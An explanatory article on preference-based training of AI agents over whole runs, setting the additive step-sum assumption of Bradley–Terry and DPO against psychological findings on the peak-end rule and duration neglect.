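# How people judge long AI agent runs, and what agents trained on those judgments learn

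## What does comparing two agent runs involve, and what does the learning algorithm assume about the judge?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or editing a file, and receiving the result. Developers train agents partly by having a judge pick the better of two attempts at the same task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make attempts like the preferred one more likely. This method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

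A person comparing two agent runs judges histories that may be dozens or hundreds of steps long, whereas a person comparing two chatbot answers reads perhaps a few paragraphs of each. The learning algorithm needs an assumption about how people turn a history into a verdict, usually that they add up the value of the steps. Psychologists have found that people instead judge past experiences largely by the most intense moment and the end (the peak-end rule), so it matters how much of the training depends on the assumption that people add up the steps.

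### One comparison

Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report, which says that a program misreads dates written in European order. Agent A opens the right file at its third step, changes one line, runs the tests and stops after 12 steps with a terse note. Agent B takes 45 steps. It searches the wrong folder, deletes a configuration file, restores it, finds the fault, fixes it, runs the tests twice and closes with a clear summary. The tests pass in both cases. A reviewer reads the two logs and marks one as better. The algorithm receives only that mark, which doesn't record whether the reviewer's choice was based on the deletion, the wasted search or the summary.

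A *run* is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, from instruction to stop. Technical papers call it a trajectory. A *step* is one action together with what the agent received before and after it. *T2SPO* (2026), which describes a method for training agents over many steps, uses "step" and "turn" interchangeably for one complete exchange between the agent and its environment, which may be a file system, a browser or a phone. A *segment* is a continuous part of a run. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. It assigns a probability to each possible action, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far. Training changes the policy. A *reward model* is a separate function, fitted to human judgments, that scores behaviour.

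Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected real pairs of runs in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*. Eight annotators carried out 151 smartphone tasks, recording each task once as a user who puts privacy first and once as a user who puts convenience first. This produced 302 runs with about 8,200 steps in total, or about 27 per run. Both runs in a pair reach the goal, but one may open the browser in incognito mode or log out afterwards. The assigned role determined which run counted as preferred, so the data show what a pair of whole runs looks like but not how a judge would choose between them.

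### From a choice to a score

A choice records which run won but not by how much. To learn from thousands of choices, the algorithm needs a rule that connects them to numbers, and nearly every method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the odds. The formula also allows for inconsistent judges, who sometimes pick the lower-scoring run and do so more often when the scores are close.

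*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard training procedure. The algorithm first applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In a second phase, the agent produces new runs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but then used to train an agent, and a good predictor can still produce a poor policy.

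Nothing in Bradley–Terry fixes where a run's score comes from. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, apply it to whole runs of models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and they list several candidates. The score could be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It could also be the lowest score of any step, in which case one bad step sinks the run however good the rest is. The common choice, though, is a sum:

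score of a run = value of step 1 + value of step 2 + … + value of the last step

This is the additive assumption. Some versions discount later steps by a fixed factor, and others replace a step's reward with its regret, which is how far the step fell short of the best available action. The sum is convenient because reinforcement learning algorithms already maximize a sum of rewards over time. If judges choose by such a sum, these algorithms can train the agent directly on the values inferred from the judges' choices.

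The learning algorithm also makes a strong assumption about people, which is that they judge a run by the sum of its steps' values. Suppose a run has four steps worth +1, +1, −3 and +2, for a total of 1. The total is the same whether the −3 step comes first or last, so the model predicts that judges will split evenly between those two orders. If a fifth step worth +0.5 is added, the model predicts that judges will prefer the longer run 62% of the time. Under this model, a run with enough mildly useful steps will outscore a short, excellent one.

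### From clips to whole runs

The additive assumption entered modern practice with very short clips, where it could do little harm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 comparisons, the robots learned nearly as well as with the true reward on most tasks. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The reward model scored a clip by adding up predicted rewards without discounting, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that this could be read as assuming the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip.

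A clip of a second and a half is too short for the difference between early and late to matter much to a judge. Christiano and colleagues also removed variable-length episodes from their environments, because the point at which an episode ends gives away information about the task. Their judges therefore never had to deal with unequal lengths or meaningful endings, the two features that distinguish whole agent runs from these clips.

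Comparing whole runs is an older practice than comparing short clips. Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences between entire trajectories in 2012 and 2014. Switching to clips let Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and they chose the shortest length at which people did not spend most of their time working out what was going on. The agent trained from human feedback still failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because short clips of it are confusing.

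With language models, the unit of comparison changed again, to a pair of answers to the same prompt. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a conversation has several turns, developers normally collect a preference on only the last one. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues returned to comparing entire runs. Some work still compares segments. *SWE-Trail* (2026) starts two continuations of a coding task from the same checkpoint and has an AI judge pick one or declare a tie.

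### Direct preference optimization on whole runs

Much of the current work on agents skips the reward model and uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) writes out the version for whole runs. It starts from the goal of obtaining high-scoring runs while staying close to a reference policy, usually the agent as it was before this round of training. A constant β sets how strongly the goal penalizes departures from the reference policy. The best policy for this goal multiplies the probability of each run under the reference policy by exp(score/β), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

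Solving that expression for the score gives

score of a run = β × log(probability under the best policy / probability under the reference policy) + a constant

The constant depends only on the task, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap between two runs of the same task. The gap then contains only probabilities that the algorithm can compute, so the algorithm can train the policy directly on the choices.

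The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The environment's replies appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

score of a run = β × sum over steps of log(probability of the action under the policy / probability of the action under the reference policy)

An action that the new policy chooses with probability 0.4 and the reference policy with 0.2 contributes log 2, about 0.69, before multiplication by β, and an action whose probability is unchanged contributes zero. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same sum, without β, to measure how far training has shifted an agent's preference over complete runs.

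Each comparison produces one number, which scales the training update for every step of the run. If the reviewer prefers agent B, training makes both B's fix and its deletion of the configuration file more likely. Truong and colleagues consider this the method's main weakness. Over many comparisons, training can still credit the right steps, provided that good steps appear more often in winning runs than in losing ones. Whether they do depends on how the judges choose.

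The derivation is exact only when the environment responds deterministically, as Xiong and colleagues note, because a policy cannot control what a web page sends back. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) works from step rewards instead of a score for the whole run. Each step adds its own copy of the constant, so the constants don't fully cancel when two runs differ in length. The paper fixes this by normalizing for length, and the resulting formula gives the first step the most weight and the last step the least. With almost no discounting, the last step of a 45-step run would count about one forty-fifth as much as the first. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents with the mean over steps instead of the sum, so forty equally good steps score no higher than ten.

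These are large differences in how much a step counts, and Shi and colleagues chose their weights to make the algebra work, without evidence about judges. Weights affect results. In the smartphone study, ordinary DPO scored 31.9 on a measure of how well the agent complied with the user's privacy attitude, while a version that gave more weight to the privacy-relevant steps and ignored padding scored 46.2.

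Summing over steps is also a weaker assumption in DPO than in the 2017 reward model. That model valued each step using the current observation and action, or the last four frames in Atari. In DPO, each term depends on the whole history up to that step, so the terms can in principle add up to any score for the run, including one a judge based on a single moment. If a judge does not add up steps, a reward model that values each step in isolation will fit her choices badly, but DPO may fit them well and then train the agent toward whatever she based them on.

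### Why compare whole runs at all

An alternative is to check whether each agent succeeded. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) uses a pass or fail at the end of each run. But two agents often both pass or both fail. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) measured how often this happens across five families of benchmarks, including text-based household tasks, office work and software engineering. Success rate produced a tie in 74.9% of comparisons on individual tasks. Counting partial progress reduced this to 49.7%, and three measures that also include how soon each run reached each level of progress reduced it to about 35%. The extra distinctions do not seem to be noise, since none of the measures showed a significant difference when the two runs came from the same model.

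Diaz used no human judges. The measures favor runs that reach the same progress sooner, a stated preference that Diaz concedes may not suit every domain. The result shows that runs contain information that a pass mark discards, but it doesn't show whether people reading those runs would pick up the same information.

Coding agents can also reach a correct result by an inefficient or fragile route, as *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) observes. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) scored 155,144 successful coding runs on how the agent went about the task, without looking at the final patch. Models trained on the top-ranked runs did better than models trained on a random selection, so the differences among successful runs mattered for training.

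The value of a single step is hard to define because an early search query may do its damage ten steps later. Truong and colleagues argue that rewards for single steps would therefore be noisy or inconsistent. But a judgment of the whole run gives little information about what each turn contributed, as *A²TGPO* (2026) notes. To address this, *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns on which the reference policy was unsure. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares single actions instead of whole runs, pairing an expert's action with a likely mistake by the agent in the same situation. With this method, a small model's success rate on simulated retail customer service was 41.4%, up from 21.7% under plain imitation. The method requires expert demonstrations, which are scarcest on tasks where people can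 recognize good work but not readily produce it.

Much of this training involves no human comparisons. Truong and colleagues rank runs by correctness, as graded by a language model, minus small penalties for tool calls and length. Zhang and colleagues pair a stronger model's success with a failure by the model being trained. People judge runs when no test can determine which is better, for instance in public arenas where users vote on agent runs, and the assumption about the judge begins to matter in those cases. If the reviewer of the date bug prefers agent B, an additive learner assigns B's 45 steps a higher total value than A's 12. But the reviewer may have remembered the clear summary and forgotten the wasted search. What do the reward model and the agent learn if judges do not add up the steps?

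## How do people judge an experience once it is over?

In the early 1990s, psychologists began testing something close to the additive assumption, using pain and pleasure instead of an agent's steps. People reported how they felt from moment to moment during an episode, then judged the episode as a whole. The early experiments led to the peak-end rule, and psychologists also found that the length of an episode made little difference to how people judged it. Later work has complicated the peak-end rule more than the finding about length.

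### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while a hidden pump slowly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds unpleasant, but less so than the first 60. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. Throughout both trials, the student used a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. Each student expected a third trial, and the experimenter let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

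The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute, so anyone trying to minimize pain would choose the short trial. Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so the preference did not come from having to report discomfort every second.

The preference for the long trial depended on the relief at the end. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points while the water warmed, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief; six chose the short trial and five the long one. Eleven people are too few to settle much, but someone judging by total pain would have chosen the short trial every time, and these students gave almost no weight to an extra 30 seconds of pain.

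Failure to notice the difference in length seems to explain little about the students' choices. Of the 32 students, 17 correctly identified the longer trial, nine saw no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one. Kahneman and colleagues describe the 17 as most of the group, though that is a thin majority. A student's view of which trial lasted longer correlated only weakly with his choice (0.16), while his view of which trial caused more discomfort overall correlated strongly with it (0.80). The researchers conclude that people can often retrieve the length of an episode but don't think to use it.

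The researchers also call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned any advantage of the long trial that might have made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water.

### Films and colonoscopies

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) varied length more directly. They selected 12 plotless film clips, six pleasant (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant (such as an amputation), and made a short version of each from roughly its first third. Thirty-two students each watched some clips in the long version and others in the short one. As they watched, they moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and after each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimeter line.

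The pleasant clips averaged 37 seconds in the short version and 111 seconds in the long one. Tripling the length raised the average overall rating from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Length could still affect ratings indirectly by changing how people felt as they watched. Viewers of the short clip of a puppy playing with a flower still felt mildly positive when it stopped, whereas viewers of the long version had drifted to neutral and rated the clip slightly lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore define *duration neglect* as duration having little or no effect on overall judgments beyond its effect on feelings in the moment. In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the same clips. Length again had only a small effect, which was even smaller for students who ranked the clips from memory without knowing beforehand that they would have to.

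The same pattern appeared in hospitals. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied people undergoing colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel, or lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients rated their pain every minute and later judged the total pain of the procedure. These judgments correlated strongly with the worst rating and with the ratings from the last three minutes (p < 0.005 for each). The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Length is relevant to total pain, but patients did not remember the longer ones as worse, either right afterwards or a month later.

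Such a correlation doesn't show whether a gentler ending causes a better memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomized trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor prolonged the procedure by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument still in the rectum at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports that these patients felt less pain in the final moments, rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and were significantly more likely to come back for a repeat colonoscopy. The patients did not know why the procedure went on longer, and Armitage notes that the effect might shrink if doctors told them.

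### The rule as a formula

The peak-end rule says that the remembered value of an episode is close to a weighted average of two readings:

remembered value ≈ w × (feeling at the peak) + (1 − w) × (feeling at the end)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is one half in the simplest version. Every other moment has a weight of zero. The weights add up to one however long the episode lasts, so its length does not affect the result.

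The readings from the cold-water experiment show how this reverses the ranking of the two trials. After 60 seconds, average discomfort stood at 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the warming it fell by about 2.65 points, to roughly 5.7. If the reading at 60 seconds is taken as the peak, equal weights give

short trial: (8.4 + 8.4) / 2 = 8.4

long trial: (8.3 + 5.7) / 2 = 7.0

so the rule predicts that students will remember the long trial as milder. A running total gives the opposite answer. The last 30 seconds, at an average discomfort of about 7, add some 210 points to the long trial's total and nothing to that of the short one.

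Kahneman and colleagues describe this as a violation of *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding a painful moment to an episode can only make it worse and adding a pleasant one can only make it better. A sum of the moments always follows this principle, because another painful moment can only lower the total. The peak-end rule violates it whenever the added ending is less intense than the old one. Adding a period of milder pain to the end of a painful episode improves the memory of it, and adding a merely pleasant encore to a thrilling concert makes the memory worse. Moments added in the middle have no effect unless one of them sets a new peak.

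### Why a few moments might stand for the whole

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain the rule by comparing memory to a set of snapshots rather than a film. If memory keeps only a few snapshots, a person judging the whole experience can only average them, and a snapshot doesn't show how long its scene lasted. Replaying a film would give long stretches more weight than short ones. Kahneman and colleagues suggest a parallel with vision, which seems to describe objects by their edges and corners. People may similarly represent an episode by its turning points and extremes.

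The last moment of an experience seems to count because people see it as the ending, not simply because it is the most recent. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, which she and Kahneman describe, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some believed that the acquaintance would end that day, while others expected to meet again. Among people who thought it was over, feelings during the last conversation closely matched their verdict on the whole relationship. Among people who expected to meet again, there was no such match, although the last conversation was just as recent. In a later review, *Extracting Meaning from Past Affective Experiences*, Fredrickson (2000) proposed that the moments that dominate people's judgments are those rich in personal meaning, and called the evidence for the rule robust but qualified.

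Kahneman and colleagues raised some of the qualifications in their 1993 paper. They expected duration to matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people had anticipated, and opening moments to dominate sometimes. They also thought that how fast things improve or deteriorate plays a part. They noted that when an episode ends in disappointment, the hopeful high point before it may have no effect on how people judge the episode.

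### Peaks and ends against the plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from three decades of research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores, which combine the most intense moment and the final one, correlated with later judgments at r = 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), or about a third of the variation in those judgments. They predicted judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend over the episode or how much feelings varied. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as peak-end scores did.

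This tie is hard to interpret, because episodes with an awful peak tend to be bad on average too. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) notes that in earlier diary studies peaks correlated with the average at around 0.8 and ends at 0.6 to 0.7. Peaks and ends would therefore predict people's verdicts fairly well even if people were averaging everything. To show that people give these moments too much weight, a study has to show that peaks and ends help predict verdicts even after the average is taken into account.

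Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, compared how well the peak, the end and the average predict remembered discomfort from mental work. They had 401 people watch numbers appear on a screen and keep adding the last two, in five to nine blocks of about a minute each. The hardest block always came somewhere in the middle, which helped to separate the peak from the end. People rated their discomfort after every block, and a few minutes after finishing they rated their total discomfort. The average of the block ratings correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.86, the peak at 0.84 and the end at 0.76. Together the peak and the end explained 73% of the variation in remembered discomfort, and adding the average raised this by 3.8 percentage points. Adding the peak and the end to the average gained 2.4 points, so each approach captures a little that the other misses.

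By contrast, discomfort in the last block predicted people's willingness to do the task again, but peak discomfort did not. Together, the two explained only 5% of the variation in willingness. How well people thought they had done explained another 8%, while how well they had actually done made no difference.

Scharbert and colleagues ran a much larger study in everyday life. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported several times a day how happy they felt, giving 131,575 reports in all. At the end, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." Some also rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, while others estimated the average of their earlier answers. The table shows how strongly a person's average report, happiest report and last report each predict each retrospective rating when all three are used together.

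| Retrospective question | Average | Happiest moment | Last moment | Variation explained by the average alone | With peak and end added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general (1,889 people) | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks (411) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Own average answer (374) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

For the general question, the peak and the end clearly affect the answer, but the average has about four times the weight of either. For the past four weeks, only the last moment has a detectable effect, and when people estimate their average, neither moment does. The second and third groups were much smaller, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed there. Asking for an average also did not remove every distortion, because the happiest week did influence people's estimates of their own average (a weight of 0.21)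 when Scharbert and colleagues used it in place of the happiest moment. A good week may sway a judgment of a month more than a single good moment among dozens because it lasts longer.

### Mixed experiences, whole days and long delays

The early experiments used simple, mostly uniform episodes, such as a hand held in cold water, a painful examination or a clip of penguins. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) argue that most of life is more varied. They showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film in which the viewer is an android. Two scientists celebrate bringing the android to life, then one attacks the other and moves to erase the android's mind. Each student retold the story and rated each part and the film as a whole.

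Immediately after the film, the most positive part on its own explained 41.9% of the variation in how good or bad people rated the experience overall. The average across the parts explained 29.3%, and the ending did not predict the ratings reliably. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, explaining 46.2%, while the mean of peak and end explained 29.1%. The sample was small, at forty students, and they rated the parts from memory after the film, which might favor any measure that reflects how they had reconstructed the story. Still, the peak-end rule makes a clear prediction for a film with a dark ending, and the ending did not dominate the ratings.

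Whole days fit the rule even less well. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. In a 2009 study, Miron-Shatz had people in three national samples break a day into episodes and rate each one. The average of these ratings, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they judged the day. They largely ignored how the day ended. Peaks mattered mainly when they compared the day with other days, which is relevant here because preference data consist of comparisons. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, average happiness again best predicted recalled happiness. *How was your day?* (Neubauer et al., 2020) likewise found that people's evening ratings stayed fairly close to the average of their reports during the day.

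The effect of delay is less consistent. Li and colleagues discuss another holiday study in which peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations for the first three weeks after they returned, but not at seven weeks. They suggest that by then people rely more on general knowledge about the trip than on memories of particular moments. In the film study, the balance had shifted within about a week. But the colonoscopy patients' judgments still followed the worst and last moments a month later. The intensity of the pain may explain the difference, although no study in this group varied both intensity and delay.

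People also seem to remember good and bad experiences differently. Neubauer et al. found that memories of negative feelings were biased slightly toward the peak and the most recent moment. Scharbert and colleagues found that the peak influenced memories of anxiety more than the end did, whereas only the end influenced the four-week happiness rating. This may be because, as Li and colleagues mention, bad experiences more often have a single worst point and a definite finish, while pleasant ones tend to trail off. In a study of meals, people showed clear duration neglect but hardly any effect of the peak or the end.

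Li and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule and averaging compete, and that the peak-end rule has more influence when an episode is more intense and divides more clearly into parts. Their own survey of 324 clinic patients provides little evidence for one over the other. Trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with ratings of the end of the visit, 0.84 with ratings of its course and 0.83 with ratings of its high points. Patients gave all these ratings in one sitting, so a good or bad overall impression could have raised or lowered them all.

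Peaks and ends predict overall ratings best for short, self-contained tasks. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn either four or eight words with a phone app. The students' overall rating of how the session felt correlated at 0.76 with the mean of their peak and end ratings, but at only 0.31 with the mean of their ratings for all the pages. The eight-word group did not rate the session differently from the four-word group. A second experiment, with 56 students, added warm colors and a cartoon character to the page announcing that the task was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Either change improved the overall rating, and the second change added less when the first was already in place. The samples are small, and students rated the pages while watching a replay. The second experiment is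 still informative because it changed particular moments without changing the learning task.

Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment by Finn that is a closer parallel to the cold-water experiment. People studied a short list of difficult Spanish vocabulary and a longer list with just as many difficult words followed by some easier ones. They preferred to repeat the longer list and remembered it as less difficult, although it took more work in total. Finn and Miele found that people preferred mathematics tests with easy problems at the start or the end to tests with easy problems in the middle, so a good beginning apparently has some of the same effect as a good ending.

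### How much survives

The peak-end rule does not fully explain how people remember experiences. People's judgments of weeks, days and varied episodes reflect how they felt on average, and peaks and ends usually add a few percentage points of explained variation. These results come from regressions on naturally occurring experiences, in which the peak, the end and the average mostly rise and fall together. The cold-water and colonoscopy experiments changed the ending while leaving the earlier part alone, and many people then preferred an episode that contained more pain. An ending can therefore have a modest effect on ordinary memories and still decide which of two otherwise similar episodes people choose.

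Duration neglect is better supported than the peak-end rule and doesn't depend on it, because an average also ignores length. Twenty equally pleasant moments have the same average as five. Adding a moment that is pleasant but below average lowers the score, so averaging also violates temporal monotonicity. In many of the studies that favor the average, it can't be distinguished from a sum because every participant judged a period of the same length, such as a day or four weeks. Hsu and colleagues varied the length and asked for the *total* amount of discomfort. People's answers correlated more closely with the average (0.86) than with the actual total (0.72), and their correlation with duration was −0.03.

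Their longest task was less than twice as long as their shortest, whereas a 45-step agent run has almost four times as many steps as a 12-step one. But the films differed in length by a factor of three and the colonoscopies by a factor of up to 17, and the results were much the same. Researchers still disagree about when duration does affect people's judgments, such as when something draws attention to it, but the additive assumption requires it to affect them in every case.

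## Does the rule hold for people who watch, read or compare?

The people in these experiments judged their own pain, effort or pleasure, mostly from memory. An annotator comparing two coding agents isn't harmed when one of them deletes a file, and she can usually scroll back through the log. If the peak-end rule comes from how people remember feelings, it may have little effect on her judgments. Several experiments have tested people in situations closer to hers, and the results vary considerably with the task.

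### Judging someone else's discomfort

In 1992, Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by a student who was sitting in a vibrating room or listening to drilling noise. The readers then gave each episode an overall score. Kahneman and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination of the peak and final ratings explained 94% of the variance in these scores. Duration added only 3 percentage points, although the longest episodes in the main set lasted more than twice as long as the shortest.

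Readers also judged the list 2-5-8-4 to be much milder than 2-5-8, although the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort. Here is how each list scores under three ways of combining the numbers:

| Way of combining | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 2-5-8-4 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | 2-5-8, barely |
| Mean of peak and end | 8 | 6 | 2-5-8, clearly |

Averaging and the peak-end rule both make the longer episode look milder, but the average changes by only a quarter of a point, so a large difference in people's judgments fits the peak-end rule better.

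Memory cannot explain this result, because the readers had every number in front of them. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, make this point and also question whether the readers were using peaks and ends. They gave the same task to 37 students, whose mean scores for the episodes correlated at 0.89 with the original ones. Simple averaging best described the scores of 59% of the students, the peak-end rule 19% and adding 5%, while none of the three fitted the rest.

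This was not visible in the group's mean scores, which correlated at 0.87 with the average of each list and at 0.84 with its peak-end score, so either rule seemed to describe everybody. When Liersch and McKenzie left out the 19% who followed the peak-end rule, the correlation with the average rose to 0.95 and the one with the peak-end score fell to 0.63. A minority with a strong habit can shift a group's mean, and a reward model fitted to pooled judgments from many annotators has the same problem.

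The split between the two rules differed among another 38 students, who saw the same numbers in a form with ten slots, some of them empty. Of these students, 58% followed the peak-end rule and 29% averaged. Liersch and McKenzie think the change was most likely due to chance. Adding remained rare, at 8%, though it became the most common strategy when the ratings appeared as bar charts. So for people who read lists of numbers, the evidence against the additive assumption is stronger than the evidence for any particular other rule.

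Reading a list differs from watching events unfold, but the colonoscopy study included people who watched. After each procedure, the doctor and the nurse separately judged the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the clinicians' judgments also followed the worst and final moments and had no relation to how long the procedure took.

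These clinicians are perhaps the closest match in the early experiments to an annotator who follows a run from start to finish, because they were trained observers and felt none of the pain themselves. But they were estimating what another person had felt, and relying on the worst and last moments might have been sensible if they knew that patients remember those moments. An annotator has to decide how well an agent worked, and the agent's worst moment may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the agent repaired the damage.

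### Adding up payments

Payments are easier to add up because every amount is in the same unit. In *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences*, Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000) had people choose between series of payments under two conditions. In one, people simply received the payments. They generally chose the series with the highest total, and a series' peak, end and length had no systematic effect beyond that total.

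Other people, whose payments depended on their effort and performance in strenuous tasks, often failed to choose the series with the highest total. They showed strong duration neglect and a weaker, though still significant, preference for a good ending. The number of peak losses in a series also strongly affected how attractive they found it. This doesn't fit the simplest peak-end formula, in which a second loss as bad as the first makes no difference.

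An annotator seems more like the people who merely received money, because she didn't do the work in the log. That would support the additive assumption if each step of a run had a stated value, as payments do, but a reviewer has no set way to work out how many useful searches make up for one deleted configuration file. A user who has spent an hour correcting the agent is more like the people who earned their money, since she has put effort into the outcome.

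People also may not add amounts up even when they share a common unit. In *The Hedonics of Debt*, Shin, Cohen and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would accept loans with various down payments, monthly payments, final payments and durations. People neglected duration and gave too much weight to the final payment, but they also attended closely to the monthly or average payment. They were reading about future payments, so neither memory nor past effort can explain why they neglected duration.

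### Coins and the leaky integrator

*Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* (Vestergaard and Schultz, 2015) measured how people combine values that arrive too fast to add. Sixty-one young men watched gold or silver coins of different sizes appear on a screen at about three per second, in sequences of up to 19. An auction beforehand had measured how much each man valued each size of coin. In the main experiment, each man watched two sequences, then chose one and received its value without seeing it again, so he had no reason to care about the order of the coins.

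Order still mattered. When two sequences contained identical coins, eight men chose the rising one 78% of the time. When both sequences were flat and one was longer, they chose the longer, more valuable one 79% of the time. But when the longer sequence fell and the shorter one rose, they chose the more valuable sequence only 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Another 32 men saw rising and falling sequences in all combinations with long and short ones. They chose the less valuable sequence in 29% of cases when its rising order favored it, and in 13% when the order favored the more valuable sequence. The order of the coins roughly doubled their errors, but they still chose the more valuable sequence most of the time, although Vestergaard and Schultz describe a systematic preference for rising sequences that are worth less. Most of the men said afterwards that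 they had looked for the sequence with the most large coins and tried to ignore the pattern over time.

To explain the errors, Vestergaard and Schultz propose that people keep a running value and update it with every coin. The model is a *leaky integrator*, which means that it accumulates value while gradually losing what it accumulated earlier. For one coin at a time, the update can be written as

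new running value = old running value + a × (latest coin − old running value)

The running value starts at zero, and the constant a lies between 0 and 1. Each coin moves the running value toward the coin's own value and multiplies the influence of every earlier coin by 1 − a. If a is close to 1, almost only the last coin counts. If a is very small, all coins count almost equally, so comparing two running values is nearly the same as comparing two sums.

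Take a falling sequence of coins worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a rising one worth 2, 3 and 4, with a set to 0.2. The falling sequence is worth 10 and the rising one 9. The running values are

falling: 0.80, 1.24, 1.39, 1.31

rising: 0.40, 0.92, 1.54

The rising sequence ends with the higher running value, although it is worth less. In the falling sequence, the final coin lowers the running value from 1.39 to 1.31, even though a coin worth 1 is better than nothing. The leaky integrator can therefore violate temporal monotonicity without giving the peak extra weight.

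The model then turns the two final running values into a probability of choice. Leaving aside any bias toward one option, it is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−B₀ × log(running value of A / running value of B)))

where B₀ measures how sharply the person distinguishes between the options. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with B₀ × log(running value) as the score. A judge like this would satisfy the part of the learning algorithm's assumptions that concerns inconsistent choices, and violate only the part that says the score is a sum over steps.

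Vestergaard and Schultz compared how well six models fitted the choices of the 32 men. The leaky integrator fitted best for 13 men, a model with a built-in bias toward rising sequences for eight, and plain addition without any bias for only five. Eight men had no measurable leak, and they chose the less valuable sequence about 10% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. People evidently differ a good deal in how much of the early part of a sequence they lose.

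For the men who did lose some of it, the average time constant was 12.2 seconds, the time a coin's weight takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. A sequence of 19 coins lasts under seven seconds, so the first coin would still count about 60% as much as the last. The peak-end rule is much more extreme because it gives most of the middle coins no weight.

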